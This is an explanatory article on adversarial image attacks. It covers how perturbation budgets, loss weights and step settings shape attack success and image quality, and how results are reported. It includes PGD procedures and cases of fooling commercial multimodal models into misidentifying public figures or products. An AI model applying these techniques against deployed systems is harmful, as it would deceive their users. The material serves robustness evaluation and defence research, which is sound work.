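# How the strength of adversarial image attacks depends on perturbation budget and loss weights, and how to report it

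## What do the perturbation budget and the loss weights control?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image a label. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the classifier assigns the wrong label, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives a typical case. The network VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but it predicts a different category after each pixel value is changed by no more than 4/255, which is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers run such attacks to learn what a hostile user could do to a deployed system and to measure how a model behaves in the worst case rather than on average.

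An adversarial attack must change an image enough to alter the model's label while leaving the image looking intact. The perturbation budget and the loss weights control this balance. The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make. A loss weight, written c or λ, sets how much one term of the attack's objective counts relative to another, such as fooling the model relative to keeping the image close to the original.

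An attack's success rate also depends on its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack called MI, which fooled four undefended networks on 31% to 86% of images when untargeted. Its success rate stayed below 3% when targeted.

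An attack's strength depends just as much on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute how each pixel affects its output. A transfer attack doesn't need this access, because the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. The MI figures above are transfer results.

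### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Files store each number as a level from 0 to 255, and attack papers usually rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. Write x for the clean image and δ for the list of changes. Two norms, or measures of length, do most of the work:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change in the list. A cap of 8/255 on it lets every value move by up to eight levels, with no limit on how many values move.
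- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It adds up change across the whole picture.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank two perturbations in opposite order. On a 0–1 scale, changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 1. Changing every colour value of a 224×224 image by eight of the 255 levels gives an L∞ norm of only 0.031 but an L2 norm of about 12.2. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states its norm and scale. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both norms on the 0–1 scale and notes that no such distance perfectly measures what people see.

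### Capping the change

The commonest way to set up an attack puts a hard limit on the change and pushes the attack loss as high as it will go:

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here y is the correct label and J is the attack loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this problem the inner step of a training method in which the model learns from the worst change the attacker can find. The formula has changed little since, and *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same one.

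Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic method for solving it. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: reset any value that has gone more than ε from its original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside 0–1 to the nearest valid one.
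5. Return to the gradient computation, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, one round is x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, with a budget ε of 8 levels and a step size α of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps if its gradient stays positive, and the projection cancels the fifth step. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum level. The older fast gradient sign method, which Guo's robin example uses, takes a single step of size ε.

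Step size and step count determine how much of the budget the attack can use. With a budget of 16/255, Dai and colleagues run most attacks for ten steps of 1.6/255, which is just enough to change a pixel value by the full budget; for PGD they use steps of 2/255. If they doubled the budget but kept the ten steps of 1.6/255, no pixel value could change by more than 16/255, and the extra budget would go unused. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) sets each step to a quarter of the budget and runs 40 steps from each of five starting points.

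More steps strengthen an attack only up to a point. On two small-image datasets, Mądry and colleagues saw the attack loss rise quickly and then level off, and 100,000 random starts on the same image ended at very similar loss values. The number of steps needed varies with the model and the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise.

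The budget is the maximum change an attack is allowed to make. The realised perturbation, the change it actually makes, can be smaller, though its L∞ norm is seldom far below the budget. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on models that read both images and text, with a budget of 8/255. The largest realised change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset, and the averages were just below that. But the L∞ norm measures only the most-changed value. The objective treats all changes within the budget alike, whether they push a tenth of the values to the limit or nearly all of them, so two attacks with equal budgets can look quite different.

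### Weighing the change against the attack loss

The other standard formulation has no cap. It charges for distortion instead:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), subject to every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

D is the distortion term, often an L2 distance. The sign convention for the attack loss f is now reversed, so f is positive while the attack is failing and zero or negative once the model gives the label the attacker wants. The weight c multiplies the attack loss, so a larger c puts more emphasis on success relative to keeping distortion low. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack takes this form, point out that for some value of c, the best solution to the weighted problem is also the smallest change that succeeds.

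Suppose an attack changes an image by a single number δ and minimizes δ² + c · max(4 − 2δ, 0), where δ² is the distortion, the second term is the attack loss multiplied by its weight c, and the label flips at δ = 2. For any c up to 2, the minimum is at δ = c, so the attack fails at c = 1 and succeeds at c = 2. Raising c further changes nothing because the attack loss is already zero. A more resistant image, with attack loss max(8 − 2δ, 0), flips only at δ = 4. With c = 2, the attack on this image stops at δ = 2, which distorts the image without flipping its label.

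The smallest weight c that makes the attack succeed therefore differs from image to image, and a fixed c guarantees neither success nor a particular size of change. Unlike the toy example, real optimisers can also overshoot when c is large, which is one reason Carlini and Wagner search for a separate c for each image.

Papers differ on which term the weight multiplies. In an earlier version of the same idea, which Carlini and Wagner trace to Szegedy and colleagues, c multiplied the distortion term, so raising it made the attack weaker. If a report gives only "c = 10", readers can't tell whether a larger c would strengthen or weaken the attack.

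An attack can use both a cap and a weight. Dai and colleagues add a distortion penalty λ‖δ‖∞ to the objective but keep the budget ε, so the perturbation stays within ε for any value of λ.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) treats fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways of solving the same problem with two objectives, a low classification margin and a small change to the image. Fixed-budget attacks search for the worst error within the budget ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, search for the smallest change that causes an error.

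### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, so it depends on which images are counted. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it fail on 400 of those 800. The success rate is 50% on the initially correct images and 60% on all 1,000, provided the other 200 stay wrong. An attack that did nothing would score 0% by the first count and 20% by the second. In general, with clean accuracy a (the share correct before any attack) and success rate s on the initially correct images, the all-image rate is (1 − a) + a·s.

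Papers use both counts. Cinà and colleagues define success across the whole dataset, so their curves start from clean accuracy at ε = 0, and every image the model already misclassifies counts as a success without any perturbation. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the original image to be correctly classified, while others count any change from the model's original prediction as a success.

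This inflation can account for an attack's entire reported success rate. Zhao and colleagues chose images that several ordinary networks all classified correctly, so for those networks the success rate counted only errors caused by the attack. They then used the same images on a network that had been trained on attacked images to resist attacks. That network misclassified 22.2% of them before any attack. PGD images transferred from another network had a success rate of 22.1%, so the attack had no measurable effect.

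Targeted attacks have a similar problem, because a model may give some images the target label before the attack. For some experiments, Yao therefore also reports "induced" success, which excludes those images and counts only images the model initially classified correctly.

The success rate also depends on which models it is averaged over. Dai and colleagues average their headline rate over seven target networks and the surrogate, on which the attack is white-box. They report 32.0% for PGD. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, as it usually does, its average over the seven targets alone would be about 22%.

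### Scoring image quality

Four perceptual metrics recur in the literature.

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical size of the change, in decibels. Higher is better.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images. A score of 1 means they are identical, and higher is better.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart the network's internal features lie. Lower is better.
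- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of a whole set of attacked images with those of the clean set, again using a network's features. Lower is better, and the score belongs to the set, not to any one image.

The L2 norm and PSNR can be calculated from the pixel changes. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value moves up or down by 8 levels, the root-mean-square change is 8 levels. The L2 norm is then (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, and PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. Doubling the budget doubles the L2 norm and lowers PSNR by about 6 dB.

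| Every value moved by | L2 norm | PSNR | PSNR of PGD images, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB | – |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB | 33.7 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB | 28.1 dB |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 18.0 dB | – |

The calculated columns give the largest L2 norm and the lowest PSNR that any attack within the budget can produce on an image of this size. The measured PGD images have a higher PSNR than this limit because many of their pixel values change by less than the budget allows. A PSNR of 28.1 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels, where the budget allowed 16.

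SSIM and LPIPS have no simple link to ε, and their values need a reference point. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, images attacked at 8/255 had a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the clean image again as a near-lossless JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The attack was therefore about as disruptive as the crop when measured by LPIPS, but close inspection still revealed it on a minority of images.

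### A point on a curve

Because success depends on the budget, an attack is naturally described by a curve of success rate against budget. Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds that five images need changes of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 levels. The success rate is 60% at a budget of 8/255 and 80% at 16/255. The median, 5 levels, is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on at least half the images. Each run of a fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve. Cinà and colleagues object to evaluations at a single budget because the result doesn't show how the attack performs at other budgets.

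Attack success also depends on other settings, such as the number of steps. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for one transfer attack on three commercial models that read images. With budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32/255, average success was 4.0%, 28.3%, 60.0% and 80.0%. At the default budget of 16/255, raising the number of steps from 50 to 500 increased success from 29.0% to 62.3%. Success therefore fell to almost the same level when either the default budget was halved (28.3%) or the default 300 steps were cut to 50 (29.0%). A reader given only a success rate of 29% could not tell whether the budget was small, the attack ran for too few steps, or the attack itself was weak.

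## How does attack success change with the budget?

For each image that a model labels correctly, there is some smallest change that makes the model get it wrong. Call the size of that change r, in the same norm as the budget. A perfect white-box attack would find a working change whenever the budget allows one, so it would succeed on an image exactly when r ≤ ε. Its success–budget curve is then

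S*(ε) = share of attacked images with r ≤ ε

which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of r.

Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 pixel levels. A budget of 2/255 is enough for the first two, so the success rate is 40%. It rises to 60% at 4/255, 80% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. The curve of success rate against budget is steep where many images have their smallest successful change and nearly flat where few do. No image in this example has its smallest successful change between 6 and 12 levels, so raising the budget from 6/255 to 11/255 would not increase the success rate.

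A real attack's success curve lies on or below this ideal one, because the attack can succeed only on images with r ≤ ε and may fail to find a change that works. If it misses the 3-level change at a budget of 4/255, it scores 40% where a perfect attack would score 60%. The size of this gap is usually unknown, because computing r exactly is rarely feasible. A measured 40% means that the model fails on at least 40% of the images at that budget.

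### One number or the whole curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, which may be the success rate at a chosen budget, the mean of r, or the median of r. The mean equals the area between the curve and the 100% line, because the gap between them at any budget is the fraction of images with a larger r. For the five images above, the mean is 4.8 levels.

On a second model, the five images might need 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 levels. The mean is again 4.8, but which model is more robust depends on the budget. At 2/255, the attack succeeds on 40% of images against the first model and none against the second. At 8/255, the rates are 80% and 100%.

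The accuracy curves of real networks can cross. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, plotted accuracy against perturbation budget for eight models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the models, PGD-AT and TRADES, were trained on attacked images. PGD-AT was more accurate on clean images, by 87.3% to 84.9%. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale (about 13/255), but PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Their curves therefore cross at least twice.

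The usual summary numbers don't show these crossings. Under BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, accuracy at 8/255 was 48.3% for PGD-AT and 56.8% for TRADES. The median smallest change was 0.030 for PGD-AT and 0.037 for TRADES. Both measures favour TRADES, but they are hardly independent, since they come from the same stretch of the same curve. A budget of 8/255 is 0.031, just above PGD-AT's median, so PGD-AT's accuracy at that budget must be just below 50%. Dong and colleagues advise researchers to make whole curves their main result, and the crossings are a good reason to do so.

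### Why the ideal curve cannot fall

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows. A perfect attack could reuse at 8/255 any change it found at 4/255, so its success rate can't drop as the budget grows. Real attacks usually don't reuse changes found at smaller budgets. PGD starts afresh at each budget, and its success rate can be lower at a larger one.

A badly scaled step size can make an attack fail at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one. Suppose a model mislabels an image only when a particular change is between 3 and 6 levels, and the attack loss peaks in the middle of that range. The attack sets its step size to a quarter of the budget. At 4/255, each step is one level, and the attack reaches the range on its third step. At 32/255, each step is eight levels. The first step jumps over the range, the gradient then points back, and the second step returns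 the change to zero. The attack alternates between 0 and 8 levels until it runs out of steps. The optimiser causes the failure at 32/255, since the change that worked at 4/255 is still within the budget.

The curve of attack success against budget flattens if the attack's steps are too small or too few to use all of a large budget. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps needed generally grows in proportion to the distortion allowed, so a sweep that fixes both step size and step count weakens the attack at the largest budgets.

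Chance can also produce a dip. If the evaluator draws 100 new images for each budget and the success rate is near 50%, the standard error is about five points for each rate and about seven for the difference between two rates. Using the same images at every budget removes this source of error and leaves only the attack's randomness, which is usually small. Zhao and colleagues ran 23 transfer attacks five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen gave identical results every time, and the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. With that many images, a drop of more than about four points is unlikely to come from random starts.

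The success rate of a transfer attack can fall as the budget grows, even with a perfect optimiser. The attacker maximises the surrogate model's loss, and the image with the highest loss within 8/255 may be one that the target model labels correctly, even if the image chosen at 4/255 fooled it. The larger budget still contains a change that fools the target, but the attacker has no way of knowing which one. A dip in a transfer curve is therefore a reason to check the attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack is faulty.

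### Three ways to draw the curve

A minimum-norm attack takes the least computation to produce a success curve, because a single run covers every budget. This method also works for decision-based attacks, which use only the label that the target model outputs. They start from an image that the model already gets wrong and shrink its distance from the original image, so the final distances give a curve directly. Dong and colleagues drew such curves for two of these attacks. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, left decision-based attacks out of their budget sweep, arguing that a budget doesn't apply to attacks that work this way.

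The simplest way to measure a fixed-budget attack such as PGD is to run it separately at each budget. Dong and colleagues instead used a binary search on each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, then counted the image as a success at every larger budget. The resulting curve can't dip as the budget grows. This is right for describing the model, but it removes a useful test of the attack, since a dip could reveal a fault. The search can also go wrong if the attack has the step-size fault described above. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image at 4/255 but fails at 8/255 and beyond. A search between 0 and 16/255 tests 8/255 first, and after that failure it tests only larger budgets, so it misses the success at 4/255. Running the attack separately at a few budgets before the search would expose the problem.

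### What measured curves look like

Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks, which send images to the target model and use the confidence scores it returns, at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. Every attack's success rate rose with the budget. At the smallest budget, Parsimonious succeeded 27% of the time, and no attack exceeded Square's 31%. At the largest, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Differences between these attacks are therefore mostly visible in the middle of the range.

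For score-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues' query counts appear to include images that the model misclassified before the attack, recorded as needing zero queries. If the success rates include them too, part of the 27% at 1/255, the low end of that sweep, comes from errors the model made without the attack. Measuring the success rate at ε = 0 would show whether they are included, and it takes one pass over the clean images.

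Transfer success also rose with the budget for every attack that Zheng and colleagues tried, and most of the curves were roughly parallel. Four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) were very strong at large budgets but dropped more sharply than the rest at small ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these four add meaningful patterns, which need a larger budget, while other attacks add irregular noise that moves the image into a neighbouring class. In their example, an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.01 (2.6 levels) caused a photograph of a dam to be labelled "groyne", a similar-looking structure. The four steeper attacks failed at that budget, and at 0.04 they drew the model's attention away from the dam. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence is mostly attention maps of one image.

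Attack success also rises steeply with the budget in other data. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, which gives two points on each curve. The table shows six of the attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 and ViT as the targets. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network like the surrogate, while ViT is a vision transformer, with a quite different design.

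| Attack | DenseNet-121 at 8/255 | DenseNet-121 at 16/255 | ViT at 8/255 | ViT at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 79.6% | 12.7% | 21.2% |
| MI | 67.2% | 85.7% | 17.3% | 31.4% |
| DI | 91.6% | 99.0% | 20.7% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 84.1% | 97.5% | 26.2% | 61.8% |
| RFA | 22.7% | 77.7% | 17.6% | 73.3% |
| CDA | 45.4% | 99.2% | 15.9% | 82.1% |

ViT misclassified 5.3% of these images before any attack. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, FIA gained 36 points, DI gained 16 and MI gained 14. FIA was already ahead of both at 8/255, so these figures confirm that its success rises faster with the budget but don't show that it is weaker at the smaller one.

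CDA's rank changes most with the budget. It uses a generator, a network that the attacker trains once to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. On DenseNet-121, it ranked 22nd of 25 tested configurations at 8/255 and third at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues write that their findings on transferability still hold at the smaller budget, but this is hard to accept for their finding that generator-based attacks lead overall. At 8/255, GAPF came first on two of the four undefended targets, and no other generator came first on any.

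RFA's jump has a different cause. Its surrogate was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, which Zhao and colleagues give as the reason the attack is weak at that budget. At 16/255 the changes exceed that limit, and the attack's success on ViT rises from 17.6% to 73.3%. RFA is then one of the strongest attacks on ViT, which a test at 8/255 alone would not show.

### Training budget and test budget

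When training a generator, the attacker clips its output to a training budget before passing the image to the surrogate model. At test time, the attacker clips the output to a test budget, which can be different. Varying the test budget therefore produces a success–budget curve without retraining the generator, but the curve depends on the training budget.

Zhao and colleagues varied the training budget of GAP, an early generator-based attack, from 4/255 to 32/255 and found that transfer success at a test budget of 16/255 changed by about 25 points. Halving the test budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered GAP's average success over their four undefended targets by 33 points. A report that gives only the test budget therefore omits a setting that can affect success nearly as much.

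Moderate training budgets, from 8/255 to 16/255, gave the best results at every test budget, although one might expect the best training budget to match the test budget. Zhao and colleagues call this result unexpected and do not explain it. It supports the common practice of training at 10/255, at least for this attack.

### Production models in 2026

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026) tested a range of perturbation budgets on four production models that answer questions about images. They altered photographs of ten public figures so that public image encoders, used as surrogates for the production models, would represent each person as one of the other nine. They sent the 90 altered photographs to the production models and asked who was in them.

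At 4/255, the four models almost never named the intended wrong person. At 8/255, the rate ranged from 22.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 54.4% for Grok 4.2, and at 16/255 it was substantially higher. The frequency-domain attack from the previous section showed a similar pattern on three commercial models. Each doubling of the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 raised its success rate by 20 to 32 percentage points, but the gain for each additional 1/255 fell from about 6 points at the low end to little more than 1 at the high end.

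Attack success depends as much on whether the attack is targeted as on the budget. On the same 90 images at 8/255, the models failed to name the person shown in 84% to 96% of cases. That figure includes any photograph the model wouldn't have recognised anyway, so it should be reported with the failure rate at ε = 0. Even so, a budget can clearly be more than enough for an untargeted attack but barely enough for a targeted one.

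Attacks on production models can succeed even at a budget of 4/255. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an Apple Watch by at most 4/255 so that the models would identify it as a toy watch made of candy, and most of them switched their recommendation to a cheaper competitor. Attacks using pictures of medicine packets needed 32/255, probably because the models read the printed text well. The success–budget curve depends on the images and the task as much as on the model.

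### What a saturated result cannot tell

In the DenseNet-121 columns above, DI and CDA are 46 points apart at 8/255 but only 0.2 points apart at 16/255, because the larger budget brings both attacks close to 100%. A sweep can have the same problem at every budget it includes. If the five example images were tested at 16, 24 and 32/255, the success rate would be 100% at all three. It would also be 100% if every image needed a change of only one level, so the sweep shows that the smallest successful changes are no larger than 16 levels but not how large they are.

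White-box attacks on undefended networks reach their maximum success rate at very small budgets. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, BIM reduced an ordinary ResNet-56 to 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, and the median smallest change that caused a misclassification was 0.002, or about half a level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it can't hold a change that small. On a model like this, a working attack should reach 100% success at 8/255.

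*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared its attack, AdvINN, with six others at a nominal budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, all three versions of AdvINN reached 100% success, as did two older attacks, PerC-AL and AdvDrop. The success rate alone can't distinguish these five or show how much of the budget each needed.

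Some of the attacks also exceeded the stated budget of 8/255, or 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. AdvINN's realised L∞ norm was 0.03, which is within the cap, but AdvDrop's was 0.07 and PerC-AL's was 0.10, about 26 levels and more than three times the cap. The Carlini–Wagner attack also reached 0.07, as expected for an attack that limits distortion through a penalty rather than a cap. On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop's realised norm was 0.46, or about 117 levels. The "8/255" label therefore describes only some of the rows. To place these attacks on a common curve, an evaluator would have to count every image over the cap as a failure, and their success rates at 8/255 could then be much lower. AdvINN's 100% success rate shows only that 8/255 was enough, so a sweep would have to continue to smaller budgets until the rate fell.

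### Checks on the shape

For white-box attacks, the curve of success rate against budget can be used to test the attack, and Carlini and colleagues describe several checks. Success should rise with the budget, and if it ever falls, the attack is probably flawed. Even an ideal attack's curve is flat over any range of budgets that contains no image's smallest successful perturbation, and it stays flat once it reaches 100%, so their call for a strict increase can't be meant literally.

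They also ask evaluators to extend the curve until attack success reaches 100%. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails has been applied incorrectly. A weaker version of this check uses a fixed budget. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at an L∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The model must then give them all the same label. On a balanced test set with ten classes, that label is right for only 10% of the images, so any accuracy above 10% means the attack has failed. Budgets this large change the images obviously and are meant for testing the code.

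A curve that levels off below 100% often points to gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the model's errors in place but makes its gradients useless for finding them. The problem was once widespread. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that seven of nine defences from a leading conference relied on obscured gradients, and broke all seven, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Carlini and colleagues list related signs that an evaluator can look for at a single budget:

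- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- Random noise within the budget fools the model on images where the attack failed.
- An attack without access to gradients beats a white-box attack.

Dong and colleagues' results show the last sign. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of ADP, a defence that combines several networks, was 12.2% under white-box BIM but 2.4% under NATTACK, which uses only the model's scores. BIM's curve must therefore lie well below the ideal one at that budget, and someone who had run only BIM would have overestimated the defence. BIM's curve did reach complete success at larger budgets, so passing the 100% check doesn't show that an attack is near its best at the budgets people care about.

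These checks don't apply to transfer attacks. A transfer attack's success rate can level off below 100% simply because the surrogate and target models make different mistakes.

### Which budgets to sweep

A useful sweep starts where success is close to its value at ε = 0 and ends where the curve levels off. That range depends on the model and the attack. For a white-box attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, most of the curve lies below 1/255. For PGD-AT and TRADES, the median budgets under BIM were about 8/255 and 9/255, so a sweep has to go well past 16/255 to show the upper half of the curve. For targeted transfer to production models, success barely rises before 4/255 and may still be climbing at 32/255. Six runs with doubling budgets (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255) cover most cases, but undefended networks also need budgets below 1/255.

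The sweep should include the budgets used in earlier papers, which have changed over time. In 2019 the usual budget depended on the dataset. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps, they fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for ImageNet, matching most of the adversarially trained defences in their study. Later ImageNet work often uses a smaller budget. Chen and colleagues used 8/255 for their white-box comparison, and PubDef, a 2024 defence against transfer attacks, was originally tested at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues attacked PubDef at 16/255, where plain PGD succeeded on 48.7% of images and GAPF on 99.3%, and warned readers not to compare these figures with the original ones.

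Transfer research has been slower to move away from 16/255 because an attack without access to the target needs a larger change. The 2026 sweeps support keeping that budget for targeted transfer. At 4/255 nearly every attempt fails, so it is hard to tell a good attack from a bad one, and a reader might take the near-zero rate as a sign that the target is robust. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong transfer between models inherently requires larger patterns. They nevertheless ran most of their tests at 8/255, as a compromise between success and image quality, and got rates high enough to compare models. A targeted transfer study would do best to report results at both 8/255 and 16/255, since the smaller budget shows whether the attack still works under a tighter cap and the larger one allows comparison with earlier work. A single shared budget is still useful in a benchmark, but it can't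 replace a curve of success rate against budget.

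## How does image quality change with the budget?

Most attacks use much of whatever budget they have, so a larger budget usually means a worse image. When Zhao and colleagues doubled PGD's budget from 8/255 to 16/255, PSNR fell by more than 5 dB, SSIM fell from 0.866 to 0.714, and LPIPS tripled from 0.058 to 0.175. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, extends the range to 32/255:

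| Budget | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Quality also varies considerably between images at the same budget. At 16/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS in *RAID* is 0.13, more than half the mean, so the average is a poor guide to the worst images.

A fixed budget changes easy images more than necessary, because an attack allowed 16 levels will generally use them even where 4 would be enough. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, instead raise the budget in stages, for example to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 levels, and stop as soon as a separate model, not used as a surrogate, is no longer confident in the correct label. Their entry won a 2021 competition among 1,559 teams, in which human referees scored image quality on a five-level scale. Its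 average quality score was 23.9% higher than the runner-up's, though the two entries probably differed in more than how they set the budget.

### How much of the budget does an attack use?

The L∞ cap limits the change to each pixel value but doesn't fix the total change. Under a cap of 16 levels, the root-mean-square change can be anything up to 16. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found that it was about 7 levels for PGD and about 12 for two versions of PGD with momentum. For the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), it is close to 16.

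Momentum raises the total change to the image because it stops pixel values from moving back and forth. PGD uses only the sign of the current gradient. MI, the basic momentum attack, keeps a running total of the gradients from all steps and uses the sign of that total. Suppose the gradient at one pixel value alternates between +3 and −1, and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels with a budget of 16. PGD alternately raises and lowers the value, so it ends where it started. MI's running total goes 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on. It is always positive, so MI raises the value ten times and reaches the cap. This probably happens across much of the image, since most pixels have small gradients, whose signs can flip easily.

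Dai and colleagues trace two visible artefacts to values at the cap: coloured speckle and ringing along edges.

Chen, Tao and colleagues argue that some attacks transfer better partly because they change the image more. They ran seven ways of updating the perturbation on four surrogate models, stopped every run at the same surrogate loss, and tested the resulting images on nine target models. The methods with larger root-mean-square changes generally transferred better. Adding a term that rewarded a larger change raised the transfer success of all seven. When the researchers instead stopped each attack at a root-mean-square change of 15 levels, almost all the methods had similar success rates. They therefore recommend reporting the perturbation's L2 or root-mean-square size beside the L∞ budget, and holding both constant when comparing attacks.

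The last experiment is weaker than it looks. With a cap of 16 levels, a root-mean-square change of 15 puts the mean squared change at 88% of its maximum, so nearly every value must be close to the cap. The methods might still differ at a root-mean-square change of 7 or 10 levels, where they have more freedom over which pixels to change.

Later results also show that perturbation size explains only part of transfer success. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, DI and PGD images have almost the same PSNR (28.0 and 28.1 dB), and so almost the same root-mean-square change, yet DI fools DenseNet-121 far more often, as the previous section showed. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) gives a clearer example from targeted attacks on commercial models at 16/255. Against GPT-6 Astra, SSA-CWA succeeded on 11% of images with a root-mean-square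 change of nearly 16 levels, while M-Attack succeeded on 40% with a change of about 9. The L2 size is still worth reporting because it takes one line of code to compute and shows when an attack gains success by using nearly all of the budget.

A perturbation with a small total can also include a few very large changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixel values. Capping the largest change, at 8/255 for two of the attacks, spread the perturbation more widely and lowered both LPIPS and DISTS, another learned metric. Both metrics also fell when only images on which the attack succeeded with and without the cap were compared, so the drop doesn't come from the capped attack failing on harder images.

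### Twenty-three transfer attacks at 16/255

Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of image quality at a single budget. They ran 23 transfer attacks and PGD at 16/255 and scored the images with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and ΔE, a measure of perceived colour difference. Every transfer attack scored worse than PGD on PSNR, LPIPS, FID and ΔE. All of them also scored worse on SSIM, except two versions of RFA, the attack with an adversarially trained surrogate. The table shows six of the attacks. Its second column is calculated from the mean PSNR.

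| Attack | Root-mean-square change (levels) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI | 10.2 | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| MI | 14.6 | 24.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| BIA | 15.0 | 24.6 dB | 0.537 | 0.400 | 230.5 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 24.5 dB | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 24.2 dB | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

MI, BIA, RFA and CDA have the same L∞ budget and nearly the same L2 size, but their LPIPS scores range from 0.226 to 0.400. Two attacks can therefore match in both norms and still differ in visibility.

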